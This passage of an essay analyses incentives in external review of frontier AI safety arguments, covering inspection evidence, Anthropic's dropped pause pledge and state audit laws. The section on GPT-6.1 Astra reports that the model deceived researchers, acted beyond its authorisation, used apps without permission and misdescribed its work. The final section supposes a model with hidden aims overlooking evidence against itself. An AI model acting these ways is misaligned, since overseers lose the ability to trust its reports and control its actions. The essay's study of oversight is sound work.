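Making the developer redo the work often isn't enough to deter weak arguments. If a developer whose weak argument fails must then produce the strong one, which takes 10 units of effort, and the reviewer catches half of weak arguments, then starting with the weak argument takes 7 units on average (2 + 0.5 × 10). That is still less than starting with the strong one. Submitting the weak argument first takes more effort on average only if the reviewer catches more than 80 per cent of weak arguments. METR's reviews didn't require even this much rework from Anthropic, which could publish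 its reports without resolving METR's significant objections.

False alarms weaken the incentive too. If the reviewer wrongly faults a quarter of strong arguments, with the same consequences, the loss has to exceed 32 instead of 16. If the reviewer faults strong and weak arguments equally often, no loss is large enough, because good work doesn't reduce the developer's expected loss.

The incentive to write a strong argument is also weakest when the model is dangerous, which is when it matters most. A developer with a safe model only has to show that it is safe, but a developer with a dangerous one has to fix it before it can honestly write a strong argument. The fix might cost 50 units, and with a coin-toss reviewer the loss would then have to exceed 96 to make this worthwhile.

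Real developers respond to more than penalties. Many engineers want the right answer whether or not anyone checks, and a company needs an honest account of the danger to make its own decisions. Penalties matter most when a deadline is close and the people who want another month of tests have to persuade colleagues who don't.

### Raising detection and raising the loss

Reviewers detect more when they understand the subject and can see the evidence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence by how close it is to a company's work. Organisation charts and board minutes are the furthest away, internal reports and staff interviews are closer, and system logs and the reviewer's own tests are the closest.

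Wider access can also hide things, because staff who know that outsiders will read their messages may move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

How much a developer loses from a bad finding depends on who learns about it and what they can do about it. Publication, on whatever terms the evaluator has negotiated, lets customers, investors and officials react. The power to delay a release can cause a larger loss, because the developer loses sales every day of the delay and a rival may launch first.

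Homewood and colleagues list three ways a company could respond when a reviewer finds that it has broken its own safety framework. It could carry on as planned, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. In their least demanding review package, one of the big accounting firms reads high-level documents, and the company announces that a review took place but delays nothing, whatever the firm finds. The chance of detection and the loss that follows it are then both close to their minimum. The most demanding package adds specialists, technical evidence, a published summary and delays in key areas.

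The proposal covers only whether a company follows its framework, so a company with a bad framework could pass even under the most demanding package.

### Random inspections in California

Field evidence that checking changes conduct comes from ordinary workplaces. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 that the regulator had not selected. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and region as an inspected one, and if several firms qualified, the closest in size was used.

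Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, reported that injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected firms relative to the others, and that the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. Levine estimated very roughly that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost production and earnings over those five years. He based that estimate on the fall in claim costs, and it would have been much lower had he used the fall in injuries.

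The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt the firms. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. They also found no significant effect on jobs, payroll or sales, but the estimate for sales was imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent.

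Levine slightly overstated the design's strength by comparing it to a clinical trial. Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which list it had drawn them from, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor therefore classed the study as non-experimental and rated its evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The department still thought inspections explained at least part of the improvement, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

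The same three researchers later studied 13,251 workplaces, some of which had been chosen by lottery for federal inspection. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that supported the work, reports that the chosen workplaces had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were not inspected, and about a quarter of the others were inspected within three years, which would have made any real effect look smaller. Three per cent is probably still a more reliable estimate than nine, because the study was much larger and its comparison group was properly random.

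Neither study separates the effect of fearing a penalty from the effect of being helped. An inspector may point out that a saw lacks a guard, which the owner would have been happy to fit anyway. The California study also left out how the threat of inspection affected firms that inspectors never visited, which is what the cost model is mainly about. Homewood and colleagues cite research closer to this question, in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. Plants in Gujarat also polluted less once auditors had reasons to report truthfully to a regulator with real powers.

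### Why injuries are easier to study than catastrophes

Researchers could run these studies because workplace injuries are common and somebody records them. Arnold Ventures' figures imply roughly 20 serious injuries per workplace over four years, or more than 200,000 across the sample, and even that was barely enough to detect a 3 per cent reduction. Researchers could not compare AI catastrophes at reviewed and unreviewed developers in the same way, because there would be none to count.

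A safety inspector also looks at the danger itself, such as an unguarded saw. But a developer can answer a risk report's reviewer by improving the argument without changing the model.

Even where harm is common, researchers need records that the inspection doesn't alter. American firms must keep injury logs, but inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order firms to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise while real ones fall. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal regulator imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few of them for poor records. Levine and colleagues avoided this problem by using insurance claims, because inspections give firms no new reason to change how they record those.

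Judging AI reviews by counting incidents runs into the same problem. Suppose a reviewer persuades a developer to monitor all of its agents instead of a tenth of them. The developer will probably report many more cases of agents exceeding their permissions, and a careless reader would conclude that the review made things worse.

Researchers could more easily test whether the prospect of review improves arguments. A developer could randomly choose half the claims in its next risk report to go to an outside reviewer, and tell the authors which ones before they began writing. Experts who didn't know which claims had been chosen would then grade them all before the reviewer saw any. Better work on the chosen claims would give the cost model some support, at least as an account of how people write.

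### Anthropic's changed pledge

The largest loss a reviewer could plausibly cause an AI developer is a halt in development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

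This greatly reduces the expected penalty in the cost model. If a pause costs 40 units and a weak safety argument has a 50% chance of being detected, the expected penalty under the old pledge was 20 units, well above the 8 units saved. If the company now expects to have a significant lead only one time in ten, the expected penalty falls to 2 units, and the company again gains by making a weak argument.

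These figures make the old pledge look stronger than it was, because they rest on the assumption that a reviewer's finding would have led to a pause. Anthropic itself decided whether its safeguards were adequate, and no outside reviewer could force it to stop. But a reviewer who found the safeguards inadequate could at least have pointed to the pledge and asked the company to keep it. Now the company can accept the finding and answer that its rivals are too close for it to pause.

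There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the developers who take the fewest precautions may end up with the most capable models. But the change also makes the penalty for a weak argument smallest when competition is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Assessments can still stop a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was built to work more independently than GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

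Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it described its work to users, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. OpenAI made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a flagship product. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) adds that some safety measures were worse than in GPT-6 Astra.

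This counts against a cynical version of the ritual critique, in which companies run tests only for show. It is much weaker evidence for external review, because OpenAI's own staff ran the tests and its own managers acted on them. The Citizen also mentions worrying results from the UK's AI Security Institute, but The Next Web describes those as tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released.

Customers would also have noticed these faults. A business doesn't want an agent that uses tools without permission and then misreports what it did. OpenAI was already dealing with incidents in which its agents had entered US government sites and an Australian health database, so another one would have hurt its business. Its commercial interest therefore agreed with its safety standards. But a model that would hide a harmful aim for years might please every customer during that time, and the safety argument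 would then be the only reason not to release it.

Cancelling the launch harmed OpenAI less than it might seem. Origo reports that the company could reuse the underlying model for further training. OpenAI released a successor on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers got their new model about two to seven weeks later than they would have with an October launch.

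The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached OpenAI's "critical" level of risk in cybersecurity and its "high" level in biology and chemistry. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was also the company's first public model to reach the "high" level for helping to develop AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters, and released the model. Under this system, a worrying result makes a model more expensive to sell, so a developer could save money with a weak argument that its model falls just below a threshold. Outside reviewers could usefully examine models that narrowly avoid the higher rating.

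### What the law attaches to a bad finding

Legislators could raise the loss without relying on a developer's promises, and two American states have now passed laws on AI audits. Illinois goes further than the other, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The governor signed the Act in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028.

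The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* raises the chance of detection. The auditor must know the subject and may see unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as confidentiality allows. The Act also protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state.

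The Act is weaker on what happens after a bad finding. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied with the Act's requirements and recommends improvements, but the Act does not require the developer to adopt them or delay a release. The Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only for particular failures, which include skipping the audit, failing to report a serious incident and breaking the company's own safety framework. An audit report that documents a breach of the framework could therefore be used as evidence against the developer.

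The Act lists the subjects that a framework must cover, but the developer largely decides what to promise, since it sets its own risk thresholds and chooses its safeguards. If a framework forbids release until a certain test is complete, the company could be fined for releasing early, but a framework that says only that managers will consider the results leaves much less to enforce. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to make fewer firm commitments, including commitments to pause.

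One clause comes close to penalising weak arguments. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and a large developer that does so can be fined. The clause exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that invents a test result is clearly at risk, but one that sincerely overstates what a small survey shows probably has a defence, unless a reviewer had already told it that the survey could not support the claim. An external review could therefore make the exemption harder to use, even if the reviewer has no power to block anything.

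The fines are small for the companies that face them. The Act treats a developer as large only if its annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million, so the maximum first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. If a developer thinks it has an even chance of paying $1 million, the fine alone gives it no reason to spend more than $500,000 on a better argument. The true chance is lower, since the Attorney General has to bring a case and win it. Even so, American bank examiners can now do less about a bank that ignores the model risk guidance. The embarrassment of a published finding may well hurt a developer more than the fine.

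California's approach is voluntary. Under SB 813, signed in September 2026, a state agency will designate "independent verification organisations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require developers to hire one. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation over conflicts of interest, poor documentation or misleading reports, so the law's clearest sanction falls on the auditor. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency.

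SB 813 creates no liability merely for failing to meet a standard. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, the performance of an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The wording doesn't mention the audit's result. A plaintiff might use a critical report against the developer, but the developer might equally present the audit as proof of care. Both Power's critics and his admirers would recognise the second use, since the developer benefits from having gone through the process.

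| | Illinois Act | California SB 813 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | The companies promised one, but the accord is voluntary |
| Must it publish a bad finding? | Yes, with redactions | No | No |
| Is there a penalty? | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for particular failures | None for the developer, though the audit may matter in a lawsuit | None |
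| Must it delay a release? | No | No | No; a board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems |

None of the three gives an outsider the power to hold back a model because the argument for its safety is weak.

### Length, stamina and cheap prose

Even a heavy penalty does little if developers can make weak arguments harder to detect. The simplest way is to write more. A reviewer who has 160 hours and needs eight to check a claim properly can check 20. If the report contains 20 claims, the reviewer checks them all and might catch a bad one 80 per cent of the time. If the developer adds 60 more and the reviewer picks at random, the chance of catching the bad one falls to 20 per cent. In the cost model, the loss needed to change the developer's choice rises from 10 to 40, although the argument is no stronger.

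Documents about frontier models are already long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reaches page 71 before it begins its chapter on preparedness, the company's term for managing severe risks. Most of those pages describe tests that a reviewer would want to know about, so length alone isn't a sign of bad faith. Bank validators have also produced overlong reports, sometimes to avoid raising anything serious.

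Reviewers who lack time to check every claim can refuse to count the unchecked ones in the developer's favour. If a conclusion depends on 80 claims and the reviewer had time to check 20, the reviewer can report that three-quarters of them are unchecked. This gives the developer a reason to use fewer claims. The reviewer can also start with the claims that would most weaken the conclusion if they were false, instead of choosing at random. A strict page limit would be a cruder remedy and might remove the evidence that exposes a flaw.

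A well-funded developer can also outlast a reviewer. It may have dozens of people to answer each objection with new analysis, while the reviewer has three people and another report waiting. After the fourth round, the reviewer may drop an objection because nobody has time to read the latest reply. This can happen even when the developer believes everything it writes.

Stamina matters less if the reviewer doesn't have to win the argument. A reviewer who can publish an objection as unresolved, with a date and a summary of the reply, can stop after two rounds without conceding. Every delay helps the developer if a release goes ahead unless the reviewer proves a fault. If the release has to wait until the reviewer is satisfied, the developer has more reason than the reviewer to settle the matter, though it will also press the reviewer to be quick.

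Language models may change these costs more than anything else. A developer can now ask one to turn a thin argument into forty fluent pages with definitions, caveats and replies to likely objections. The direct saving matters little, because if the cost of a weak argument falls from 2 units to 0.5, the loss needed with a coin-toss reviewer rises only from 16 to 19. Language models could do much more harm by making weak arguments harder to detect. Reviewers have often treated careless prose as a hint of careless thinking, and fluent writing removes that hint. Padding an argument also now takes very little effort.

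The same tools help honest authors and their critics. If AI-run experiments cut the cost of a strong argument from 10 units to 5, the loss needed falls to 9, even if a weak argument costs only 0.5. A reviewer could use a model to trace every number in a risk report to its source, or to compare this year's assumptions with last year's. METR noticed through such a comparison that Anthropic had dropped a condition. These tools are better at finding inconsistencies than dangers that no document mentions.

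The reviewer also has to choose which model to trust. If the developer's model helps write the risk report and then helps the reviewer check it, it may miss the same flaw both times. A model with hidden aims would also have a reason to overlook evidence of them. The reviewer could use another company's model instead, and test it first by planting a few known errors in the report and counting how many it finds.
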